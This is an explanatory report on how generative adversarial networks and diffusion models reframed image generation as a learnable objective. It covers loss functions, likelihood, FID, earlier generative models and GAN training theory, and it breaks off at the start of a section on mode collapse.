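# How GANs and diffusion models turned image generation into a learnable problem, and whether reframing drives progress

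## Why generating images had no obvious training objective

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from examples how to produce new data of the same kind. One trained on photographs of cats, for instance, makes new photographs of cats (Zhu and Isola, 2025, *Generative Modeling*). Much of the work on image generation since 2014 has used one of two designs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network turns random noise into images while another learns to tell those images from real ones. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss et al., 2015) introduced the diffusion model, which learns to undo noise added to training images, then generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

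People can usually tell a good picture from a bad one, but training a network requires a number to optimize, and nobody had a formula for how good a picture is. GANs and diffusion models each use a different number instead, which a computer can calculate from example images.

### Learning by lowering a loss

A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. To train the network, a computer runs a few examples through it, compares the outputs with the ones the designers want, and condenses the comparison into a single number, the loss (or training objective). Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The computer shifts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with the next few examples, many thousands of times. The designers' wishes enter only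 through the loss, so if the loss is badly chosen, the network becomes very good at the wrong task. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) compares the designer to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for.

Choosing a training objective for classification is easy because each image comes with a label giving its one right answer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network of 60 million weights that sorted 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. The last layer of such a network gives a probability for each class, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If a photograph is labeled "robin" and the network gives "robin" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. On new photographs, the true class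 was not among the network's five most likely classes only 18.9% of the time, considerably better than earlier systems.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that deep learning's most striking successes had involved discriminative models, such as those that classify images. Generative models had had less impact, which the researchers attributed largely to probability calculations that were infeasible to compute.

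Isola (2023), in *Generative Models of Images*, calls a generator the inverse of a classifier because it takes a label such as "bird" and outputs a picture. But many pictures fit that label, including a robin, a parrot, and the same robin facing left. Isola's solution is to give the generator random numbers along with the label, perhaps a hundred or more. One set of numbers might produce the robin and another the parrot. A generator is therefore a function from random noise to images, and the noise determines whatever the label leaves open. This still doesn't provide a loss, because no single picture is the correct output for a given set of random numbers.

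### Why the average of the right answers is wrong

Ordinary regression fails at image generation, even on a tiny data set. It treats a training image as the correct output and minimizes the sum of squared pixel differences between that image and the network's output, although no single correct image exists.

Let every "image" be a single pixel whose value is −1 (black) or +1 (white), with equal chance. Suppose the network must commit to one guess, $a$. Half the time the target is +1 and half the time it is −1, so the average squared error is

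$$\tfrac12 (a-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1.$$

The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, a mid-grey that never occurs in the data. Guessing grey gives a loss of 1, while guessing white gives an average loss of 2, even though white is right half the time.

Feeding the network noise does not help by itself. If the designers pair each noise sample with a randomly chosen training pixel, the noise carries no information about the pixel, and the best output for every sample is still 0. In general, squared error is lowest at the average of all the targets compatible with the input. In a photograph, the edge of an ear might fall a few pixels to the left or right, and averaging the sharp possibilities produces a blur.

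Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, made this argument about networks that predict the next frame of a video. If a pixel has two equally likely values, a network trained with squared error predicts their average, however improbable that average is. Using absolute error instead weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. On the one-pixel data, every guess between −1 and +1 has an average absolute error of 1, so black and white score no better than grey.

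Their measurements only partly support their argument. On moving regions of 378 test clips, the network they trained with squared error scored 24.7 on a sharpness measure (higher is better), against 25.0 for one whose loss also penalised wrong differences between neighbouring pixels, which fits the argument. But the squared-error network also did worse on peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is itself computed from squared error. Its score of 27.6 was lower even than the 28.6 achieved by simply repeating the last frame. Averaging cannot explain this, since an averaged guess should do well on that measure, so something else about the training must also have been at fault.

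When Isola and colleagues turned maps of labelled regions into street photographs with the absolute difference as the only loss, the pictures were reasonable but again blurry. They then checked whether an existing recognition network could find the road and the cars where the map had put them. It labelled 42% of pixels correctly, compared with 80% on real photographs. They wrote that getting a network to produce sharp, realistic images was an open problem in the design of losses.

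### Matching two distributions

The one-pixel generator should output black half the time, white half the time, and never grey. No single output can show that it succeeds. A generator that always outputs white produces a valid pixel every time but still fails, because it never produces black. Success depends on the outputs as a whole, so a loss that compares one output with one target cannot measure it.

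Statisticians describe such a collection by a probability distribution. They treat the training images as independent draws, or samples, from this unknown distribution, which is called the data distribution and written $p_{\text{data}}$. For the single pixel, it gives each value probability ½. For colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, it is a distribution over lists of 196,608 numbers, and it gives almost all its probability to the tiny fraction of lists that look like photographs. Nobody can write it down or look up the probability of a particular image. As is typical of current work, *Gauss-Newton drifting extends natural gradient descent* (2026) starts from this point, describing the task as drawing new samples from a target distribution that is typically known only through training samples.

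A generator also has a distribution, $q$, which is the distribution of the network's outputs over random draws of the input noise. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why generation is commonly regarded as harder than classification. A classifier maps individual samples to their labels, while a generator has to map one whole distribution onto another. For the one-pixel data, a very simple generator is perfect. It draws a number from a bell curve centred on 0 and outputs +1 if the number is positive and −1 if it is negative, so $q$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly.

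The goal is to make $q$ match $p_{\text{data}}$, and a loss should measure the mismatch. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) add in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that, because $p_{\text{data}}$ is unknown, a computer must be able to estimate this measure from samples alone, which makes a suitable loss hard to find.

The standard candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over real data of the log-ratio between the true probability and the model's:

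$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_{\text{model}}(x)\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It includes the logarithm of the unknown $p_{\text{data}}$, but that term does not depend on the model. Changing the weights changes only the other term, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p_{\text{model}}(x)]$, which a computer can estimate by averaging over the training images. The probability that a model assigns to real data is its likelihood, so minimising the KL divergence is the same as maximising the average log-likelihood. This method, maximum likelihood, underlies most generative modelling in some form.

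Maximum likelihood handles the pixel correctly. Suppose a model gives white the probability $\theta$ and black $1-\theta$. The average of $-\log_2 p_{\text{model}}$ is lowest at $\theta = ½$, where it equals 1 bit. At $\theta = 0.9$ it rises to about 1.74 bits, and the extra 0.74 is the KL divergence. A model that always gives grey assigns zero probability to both values in the data, so its loss is infinite. Maximum likelihood therefore rules out the answer that minimizes squared error. Researchers often report likelihood for images in bits per dimension, which is the total number of bits divided by the number of pixel values. Lower is better.

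### The normalising constant

All this assumes that the model can compute $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ for a given image. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues describe the difficulty of doing this as a trade-off between tractability and flexibility.

A tractable model, such as a Gaussian (the bell curve), is one whose probabilities come from a formula. Fitting a Gaussian to the one-pixel data by maximum likelihood takes a line of algebra and gives mean 0 and variance 1. The calculation is exact, but the model is bad because its density is highest at grey, about 0.40, and only about 0.24 at black and at white. Mathieu and colleagues note that squared error itself comes from assuming Gaussian data, so the blurred frames and the badly fitting curve both result from that assumption.

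A flexible model can take any shape. Let a neural network compute some positive number $\phi(x)$ for each image, large for plausible images and small for implausible ones. These numbers are not yet probabilities, because they need not add up to 1. Dividing by their total repairs this:

$$p(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \phi(x)\,dx.$$

The total $Z$ is the normalising constant, or partition function. For a single pixel that is either black or white, it has two terms. If the network outputs 3 for black and 5 for white, then $Z = 8$ and the probabilities are 3/8 and 5/8. But a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the sum over all such images has about $10^{7398}$ terms.

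Without $Z$, training would raise $\phi$ on the training images, and the easiest way to do that is to raise it everywhere, on static as much as on cats. Dividing by $Z$ means that one image can gain probability only if others lose it. Before 2014, researchers estimated the effect of $Z$ on the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that moves at random through the space of images and visits the probable ones more often. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues say this takes a great deal of computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues add that the procedure often fails to move properly between regions of that space, which harms learning.

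Other approaches kept the likelihood, with drawbacks that Lai and colleagues describe. Autoregressive models predict each pixel value from those before it. Each prediction chooses among a few hundred values, so normalising is trivial, but generating an image one value at a time is slow. Normalizing flows use only reversible transformations, for which the constant follows from a formula, but this restriction rules out many network designs. Variational autoencoders compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, and their samples tend to be blurry. Another way to avoid $Z$ is to model only how $\log p(x)$ changes as the image changes, a quantity called the score. $Z$ is the same for every image, so it does not affect the score.

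A generator that maps noise to images can make a picture without computing $Z$, but working out the probability of a given photograph would mean finding every noise input that produces it. Goodfellow and colleagues list the lack of an explicit probability among the disadvantages of their method. To report a likelihood at all, they placed a small bell curve on each generated sample and added the curves up. They conceded that this estimate was noisy and did poorly on high-dimensional data such as images.

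### Comparing samples with samples

That left the field needing a yardstick for finished models that could produce pictures but no probabilities. The one that stuck is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the real training images through Inception-v3, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and kept the activations of a late layer, a list of numbers that describes what is in the picture better than raw pixels do. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. For each collection they computed the mean of these lists ($m_w$ for real images, $m$ for generated ones) and the covariance matrix ($C_w$ and $C$), which records how the numbers vary together. Treating both collections as Gaussian, they took the distance between the two:

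$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and lower values are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If that feature is the pixel itself, a generator that always outputs grey scores 1 and a perfect generator scores 0. A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 also scores 0, because the formula uses only the mean and the standard deviation.

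Researchers use FID to rank generators, even ones with quite different designs, because it needs only samples. They also use it during training, as Heusel and colleagues did, to decide when a model has stopped improving.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score, an earlier measure that does not use the real images, fluctuated or sometimes moved the wrong way. Scores are comparable only on the same data set and with the same protocol. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Deng and colleagues reported an FID of 1.54 in 2026 for a generator that makes each image in a single pass through the network.

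## What it means to reframe a problem

When Isola and colleagues turned maps of labelled regions into street photographs, they hoped that designers could one day state only a high-level goal, such as "make the output indistinguishable from reality", and let the computer learn a suitable loss. GANs appealed to them because the discriminator learns from examples to tell real photographs from generated ones, and the generator's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes its images for real ones. Blurry pictures look obviously fake, so they raise the loss without anyone having to write a formula for blur.

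Their final loss still had a hand-written part, so they had not quite managed to state only the goal. They added the absolute pixel difference between the generated photograph and the real one, multiplied by 100. With the pixel difference alone, the recognition network they used as a check labelled 42% of pixels correctly. With the discriminator alone it labelled 57%, though some pictures had visual artefacts, and with both it labelled 66%. The generator also produced nearly the same photograph every time for a given map, although many photographs would have fitted. The researchers left that problem open.

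### Posing a problem and solving it

The idea that posing a problem well is a large part of solving it is older than machine learning. Einstein and Infeld wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution", which may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Their example was Galileo's proposal for measuring the speed of light. Two people with covered lanterns would stand some distance apart. One would uncover a lantern, the other would do the same on seeing the light, and the first would time the delay. Over a mile, the delay would have been about a hundred-thousandth of a second, far too short to measure in Galileo's day. More than two centuries later, Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light with a mirror in place of the second person.

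The story supports Einstein and Infeld less clearly than they suggest. Galileo had a good question and a valid method, but nobody could answer the question until equipment had greatly improved. The story could also support the view that progress comes from better tools.

Simon (1973) later made the idea more exact in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, which lists six features of a well-structured problem. One is a definite test for any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. Another is that solving the problem takes only a practicable amount of computation. Designing a house is an ill-structured problem because it starts without such a test. Simon thought that well-structured problems almost never occur ready-made in the world, and that people create them by formalising ill-structured ones.

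"Produce good images" is an ill-structured problem, like "design a good house". Minimising the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's distribution provides a definite test, but applying it to a flexible model takes far too much computation because of the normalising constant.

A substitute test can also be easy to compute but wrong. Simon's example is chess, where the best move is well defined in principle but nobody can compute it. Chess programs therefore pick the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluation function, and that move can be far from the winning move.

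Simon rejected the stronger view that the real problem solving happens while people are giving a problem its structure. If that were true, someone who worked through a series of similar tasks would find only the first to be a problem, because the structure would carry over to the rest. He did accept that people spend much of their effort structuring problems and only a fraction solving them afterwards.

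### Three conditions

Reframing means replacing a goal that no computer can score with a prediction task that a computer can score, and whose solution serves the goal. For image generation, the goal is to draw new images from the data distribution. The new training objective has to meet three conditions:

1. **Computable.** A computer can calculate it from the data at hand in a practicable amount of time.
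2. **Right optimum.** A network that reached the best possible value, given unlimited training images, would achieve the original goal or come very close.
3. **Learnable.** Gradient descent, the repeated small changes of the weights that lower a loss, makes headway on it.

An objective can meet two of these and fail the third. On the one-pixel data, squared error is easy to compute and easy to lower, but its optimum is grey. The likelihood of a flexible model has the right optimum, but nobody can compute it. The designers of a classifier care how many photographs it gets wrong, but that count isn't learnable. A tiny change to one weight almost never alters it, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction in which to move. Designers instead train on the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which changes smoothly.

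FID would fail the second condition as a training objective, because a generator could get a perfect score without matching the data. A bell curve does this on the one-pixel data.

### Changes that leave the objective alone

Many improvements to image generators are not reframings. Designers can change the network, collect more images or use more compute without changing the training objective. In diffusion models, they can also change how much each noise level counts in the loss, but the network still has the same prediction tasks. Changes to sampling, such as removing the noise in fewer steps, happen after training. A new evaluation metric only affects how people rank the models.

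These effects are hard to separate in practice. Isola and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer, and a U-Net, which adds connections that carry detail around that layer. They trained each network with two losses. The table gives the share of pixels that the recognition network labelled correctly.

| Network | Pixel difference only | Pixel difference and discriminator |
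|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 35% | 29% |
| U-Net | 48% | 55% |

The discriminator helped the U-Net and hurt the encoder-decoder. With the pixel difference as the only loss, switching to the U-Net gained 13 points, and adding the discriminator to the U-Net gained another 7. The same U-Net and combined loss scored 66% in the researchers' other experiments, 11 points higher than in the table. Those experiments computed each weight change from one image instead of ten, and the researchers attributed the gap to that setting and to random variation between training runs. The gap is larger than the discriminator's 7-point gain, so a comparison that changes the objective and several other things at once is weak evidence about the objective.

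### Hard cases

A diffusion model's network can predict either the noise in a noisy image or the clean image underneath. Simple arithmetic converts either prediction into the other, so switching between them is not a reframing, although it can change the results a good deal.

Predicting an image pixel by pixel does count. van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the probability of a whole image as a product of conditional probabilities:

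$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The probability of an image can be written as a product in which each factor is the probability of one pixel given all the pixels above it and to its left. The goal is still maximum likelihood, but the task becomes a long series of classifications, in which the network chooses among 256 possible values for each colour of each pixel.

Suppose every image has two pixels, either both black or both white with equal chance. A good model needs 1 bit for the first pixel and 0 bits for the second, because the first determines it. The total is 1 bit, the number needed to specify one of two equally likely images. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the network computes 3,072 sets of 256 probabilities, or 786,432 numbers, and avoids summing over all possible images. The objective, to minimise the average number of bits, is computable, and its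 optimum is the data distribution. It is also learnable, since gradient descent works well on classification.

Guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt while the model generates an image. Lai and colleagues place it among the methods that need no retraining, so it is not a reframing.

Training on human ratings is the most awkward case. Lai and colleagues describe adjusting a diffusion model after its main training, using data on people's preferences. Ratings are data, and a model can be trained on them with gradient descent. But if the average rating were the only objective, the best generator would always produce the single most popular picture. If people preferred white pixels to black ones, it would always output white. The goal has changed from matching the data to pleasing the raters, though that may be closer to what "produce good images" originally meant.

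### The claim in four premises

This report tests the claim that reframing drives progress more than scaling does, where scaling means using more compute, data and parameters with the same objective and method. The claim depends on four premises, and evidence could count against each.

1. Image generation was stuck for want of a learnable objective. An earlier objective that met all three conditions, and that small networks or slow computers held back, would count against this.
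2. The objectives of GANs and diffusion models met the three conditions. Training that often fails to settle would count against this, and so would networks whose images get worse as their loss improves.
3. Later gains came from the new objectives more than from scaling, data or engineering. It would count against this if older objectives caught up once researchers gave them the same compute and modern networks, or if most of the gains arrived while the objective stayed fixed.
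4. The pattern holds outside image generation. Fields that advanced quickly for years on one unchanged objective would count against this.

Zhu and Isola credit the success of generative models since 2014 to new kinds of model, better network designs and massive data sets, but they don't rank these causes, and the third premise depends on a ranking.

### The objectives that already existed

The premise that image generation lacked a learnable objective is the easiest to check, because researchers had several candidate objectives before 2014 and developed more soon afterwards, though each had drawbacks.

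Hinton's Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), describes a learning procedure from 1983. A Boltzmann machine is a network of neurons that are either on or off. Some of them hold the pixels of an image and the rest are hidden. The goodness of a configuration is the sum of the weights between all pairs of neurons that are both on, and a configuration's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its goodness. In training, the computer first fixes a training image on the pixel neurons, updates the hidden neurons at random until their statistics settle, and slightly raises the weight between every connected pair that is on together. Then it lets all the neurons run freely, so that the network generates its own images, and lowers the weight between every pair that is on together.

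In a network of two pixels joined by one weight $w$, with no hidden neurons, three of the four configurations have goodness 0, and the one with both pixels on has goodness $w$. Both pixels are therefore on with probability $e^w/(3+e^w)$, which is ¼ when $w = 0$. If both are on in half of the training images, training raises $w$ until both are on in half of the generated images too, at $w = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. On average, this procedure follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, so it moves toward the right optimum.

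The drawback of Boltzmann machines was that they took a long time to train, and Hinton calls them "too slow". A large network has far too many configurations to list, so the computer has to wait for the random updates to settle before it changes the weights.

A faster version followed 17 years later. Restricted Boltzmann machines have no connections between hidden neurons, so a single update sets them all when an image is present. Free-running generation still took many rounds of updates, so researchers replaced it with a shortcut that compares each training image with the network's immediate reconstruction of it. The shortcut worked well, but a single hidden layer seemed unable to learn the hierarchy of features needed to recognise objects. Between 2006 and 2011, researchers stacked these machines to give other deep networks good starting weights, and then found other ways to choose those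 weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues discuss two other objectives that avoid the normalising constant. Score matching, from 2005, fits the gradient of the model's log-density, called the score, to that of the data. Noise-contrastive estimation fits a model by using it to tell real data from a fixed kind of noise. Both require a formula for the density that is complete except for the constant, which many models with several hidden layers lacked. Because the noise was fixed, noise-contrastive estimation also slowed dramatically once the model was even roughly right about a few of the variables. A GAN's discriminator likewise learns to tell real data from other samples, but those samples come from a generator that keeps improving. A diffusion model can be described as a network that learns the score.

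The variational autoencoder appeared in December 2013, the year before GANs. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained two networks together. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over short codes $z$, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big).$$

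Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the true distribution of the codes that could have produced the image. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The computer can estimate $\mathcal{L}$ from samples and maximise it.

This bound could be computed, but at first it was hard to optimize, because the usual estimate of its gradient varied so much from sample to sample that Kingma and Welling called it impractical. Their solution was to draw a number $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve and set the code to $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where the encoder outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This made it possible to calculate how a change in the encoder's weights changes the code and the rebuilt image, so gradient descent could make progress on the same objective.

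Researchers gave up the exact likelihood to do this. Training can raise $\mathcal{L}$ by fitting the data better or by moving toward a model whose codes are easier to infer, and the second doesn't necessarily improve the images. Lai and colleagues add that the networks tend to ignore the codes.

Normalising flows kept the likelihood exact. *NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) presented an early version a few months after GANs appeared, and *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) made the transformation more flexible. A flow turns noise into an image through reversible steps and tracks how much each step stretches or squeezes the space. For example, if a step doubles one of the numbers and leaves the rest alone, it halves the density. In Real NVP, each step leaves some of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute how to scale and shift the others.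 Reversing the step takes only a subtraction and a division, however complicated the network that computed the amounts.

However, every step of a flow must be reversible. The perfect generator for the one-pixel data outputs white for any positive number, so nobody can recover the number from the pixel. A flow can therefore only approximate that generator. A flow also needs as many noise values as the image has pixel values.

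Pixel-by-pixel prediction is the strongest evidence against the premise. van den Oord and colleagues trace the approach back to work from 1992, more than two decades before GANs. Their main contribution was the networks, which had up to twelve layers of a type designed for sequences. They also had the network assign probabilities to 256 separate values, so when a pixel could be either black or white, it can give each half the probability instead of predicting grey. They described the resulting images as crisp, varied and globally coherent.

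Its likelihoods were good too. In a comparison by Dinh and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, the pixel-by-pixel model needed 3.00 bits per dimension, against 3.49 for Real NVP and at most 3.28 for an improved variational autoencoder. But it generated images slowly. During training, all the pixels of each photograph are known, so the computer can work on every prediction at once. During generation, it has to produce the values one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. That takes 3,072 steps for a 32 by 32 colour image and 196,608 for one of 256 by 256 pixels.

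Image generation had learnable objectives before 2014, but it lacked one that could train almost any network to produce a whole image at once. In the comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training is the only approach that allows any differentiable function as the generator and also has no difficulty with sampling. This is a real advantage, but a much narrower one than making image generation learnable.

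Removing that obstacle did not immediately produce better pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their samples were better than those of existing methods. On estimated log-likelihood, where higher is better, their GAN scored 225 on handwritten digits, against 214 for the best earlier method in their comparison. On faces it scored 2,057, against 2,110 for the best earlier method. These estimates are too noisy to support a firm ranking of the methods.

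The earlier generative models may have failed as much because of their small size as because of their objectives. Zhu and Isola point out that models before the deep-learning era were relatively small and succeeded only on simple, low-dimensional data. Researchers have since revived several of the rival objectives with much larger networks.

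## The adversarial objective: a trained judge as the loss

In a GAN, a trained network called the discriminator judges whether images look real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. As the police get better at spotting fake money, the counterfeiters have to make better fakes.

### The game and its training loop

The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data rather than from the generator. One quantity, the value function, scores both networks:

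$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1. The second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it, and it alternates between the two:

1. Generate a batch of images from fresh noise, and draw a batch of the same size from the training set.
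2. Change the discriminator's weights slightly to raise $V$ on these two batches. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a total of $k$ times.
3. Generate another batch of images, and change the generator's weights slightly to lower the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, leaving the discriminator's weights alone.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained the discriminator for one step per generator step ($k = 1$), the option that needs the least computation. Fully training the discriminator before every generator step would have taken too much computation, and on a finite training set it would have overfitted.

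Step 2 is ordinary classification with two classes, "real" and "generated". Nobody has to label the images, because the source of each one is already known. No step pairs a generated image with a particular training image, so nothing pushes the generator to output an average. In the one-pixel data, where every image is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal chance, the average is grey, which a discriminator can identify as generated every time.

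### What the generator minimises

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of the generator's images. A single image $x$ contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

to the value function. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

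Suppose a generator for the one-pixel data outputs white with probability 0.9 and black with probability 0.1. The best discriminator gives white the value 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36 and black the value 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83. Dividing $D^*$ by $1 - D^*$ gives the ratio of a colour's probability in the data to its probability under the generator, which is 5 for black. The discriminator estimates this ratio from samples alone, so nobody has to write down either distribution or compute a normalising constant.

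Putting $D^*$ back into the value function shows what the generator minimises when the discriminator is perfect. Let $m$ be the half-and-half mixture of the two distributions. Since $p_{\text{data}} + p_g = 2m$, each logarithm contributes a $-\log 2$, and two KL divergences remain:

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_g \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g).$$

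The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two KL divergences. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The lowest value the generator can reach is therefore $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$, and it does so only when it matches the data distribution. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every image.

In the one-pixel example, the mixture is 0.7 white and 0.3 black. The two KL divergences are about 0.09 and 0.12 nats, so the JSD is about 0.10 and the value function is about −1.18.

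The JSD has the same optimum as maximum likelihood, but it ranks imperfect generators differently. Suppose half of the images in the data are white. A generator that always outputs white misses the other half, so the KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes is infinite, while the JSD is only about 0.22 nats.

### The signal that reaches the generator

Freezing the discriminator at 0.36 for white and 0.83 for black shows which way the generator should move. If $\theta$ is the share of white outputs, the generator's loss is

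$$\theta\log(1-0.36) + (1-\theta)\log(1-0.83) \approx -0.44\,\theta - 1.79\,(1-\theta).$$

Each extra percentage point of white raises the loss by about 0.0135, so training lowers the share of white. Once that share reaches one half and the discriminator has adjusted to it, the discriminator scores both colours ½ and the slope of the loss is zero.

A real generator has no setting for the share of white images, so the computer works out how a small change to each pixel value of a generated image would change the discriminator's output, then traces these effects back to the generator's weights. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, this gives 196,608 numbers, one for each pixel value. A person's rating of the image would be a single number that doesn't show which pixels to change.

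Both networks must be smooth for gradients to train the generator. The discriminator must have a slope at grey, even though grey never occurs in the data. The perfect one-pixel generator jumps from black to white when its input passes zero. It gives no usable gradient, because a small change to the noise or the threshold almost never changes the pixel. Training can only approximate this jump with a steep, smooth curve.

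### Where the proof stops short

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to the data distribution, provided that the networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator step, and each step adjusts the probabilities $p_g$ directly. In practice, a finite network can produce only some distributions, the discriminator gets one small update at a time, and training adjusts $p_g$ only indirectly, through the generator's weights.

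Alternating updates can fail to converge even in a very simple game. Suppose one player chooses a number $a$ to make the product $ab$ small, while the other chooses $b$ to make it large. The only point of balance is $a = b = 0$. Each player always makes the right move against the other's current position, but if they take turns making small gradient steps, they circle the balance point forever. If they move at the same time, they spiral away from it.

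Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their networks lacked theoretical guarantees, and they relied on good performance in practice, for which their evidence was modest. The GAN beat the best earlier method on estimated log-likelihood for handwritten digits but not for faces, where the gap was about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. They also showed randomly drawn generated images next to the closest training examples, as evidence that the network had not memorised its data, and called the images competitive with those of the better existing models.

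### Why a good discriminator can be useless

The derivation suggests training the discriminator as well as possible, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that this can leave the generator with very small gradients. Early in training, when the generator has most to learn, its images look nothing like real ones, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The discriminator computes a raw score $s(x)$ and converts it into a probability, $D(x) = 1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$. With the original loss, the gradient at a generated image is the slope of $s$ multiplied by $D(x)$, so when $D(x) = 0.01$, the gradient is only a hundredth of that slope.

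To fix this, they trained the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The multiplier then becomes $1 - D(x)$, or 0.99 in the same example. The gradient for each image keeps the same direction, and the point of balance doesn't change. This non-saturating loss became standard.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that the problem is not limited to the early stages of training. A generator usually receives far fewer noise values than its images have pixel values. With 100 noise values, its outputs form at most a 100-dimensional surface in a space of many thousands of dimensions. Real photographs probably lie close to a low-dimensional surface too, and two such surfaces in so large a space almost never coincide. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists,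 with zero slope almost everywhere on both surfaces. The JSD is at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close together the surfaces lie.

This also happens with a single pixel. Suppose a generator outputs +0.99 and −0.99 with equal chance, which look the same as white (+1) and black (−1). Its JSD is 0.69 nats, the worst possible, because none of its outputs exactly equals a real one. The generator that outputs white 90% of the time has a JSD of only 0.10 nats.

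To test the theory on a real network, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a popular convolutional design, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. At each stage they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the images were very good. With the original loss, even in the best case, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates.

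The non-saturating loss avoids this, but it has an odd objective. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that with a perfect discriminator its gradient is that of

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\text{JSD}(p_g, p_{\text{data}}).$$

The JSD now has a minus sign, which pushes the two distributions apart. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from maximum likelihood, so it penalises unrealistic images heavily and missing ones lightly. A generator that always outputs white therefore has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats instead of infinity. With an imperfect discriminator, the updates can have infinite variance, but the proof assumes that errors in the discriminator's output and in its slope are independent. Arjovsky and Bottou admitted that this assumption was too strong. In their experiments, the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the generator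 had already converged.

### Mode collapse

Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario", now known as mode collapse. If the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it maps many noise inputs to the same image.

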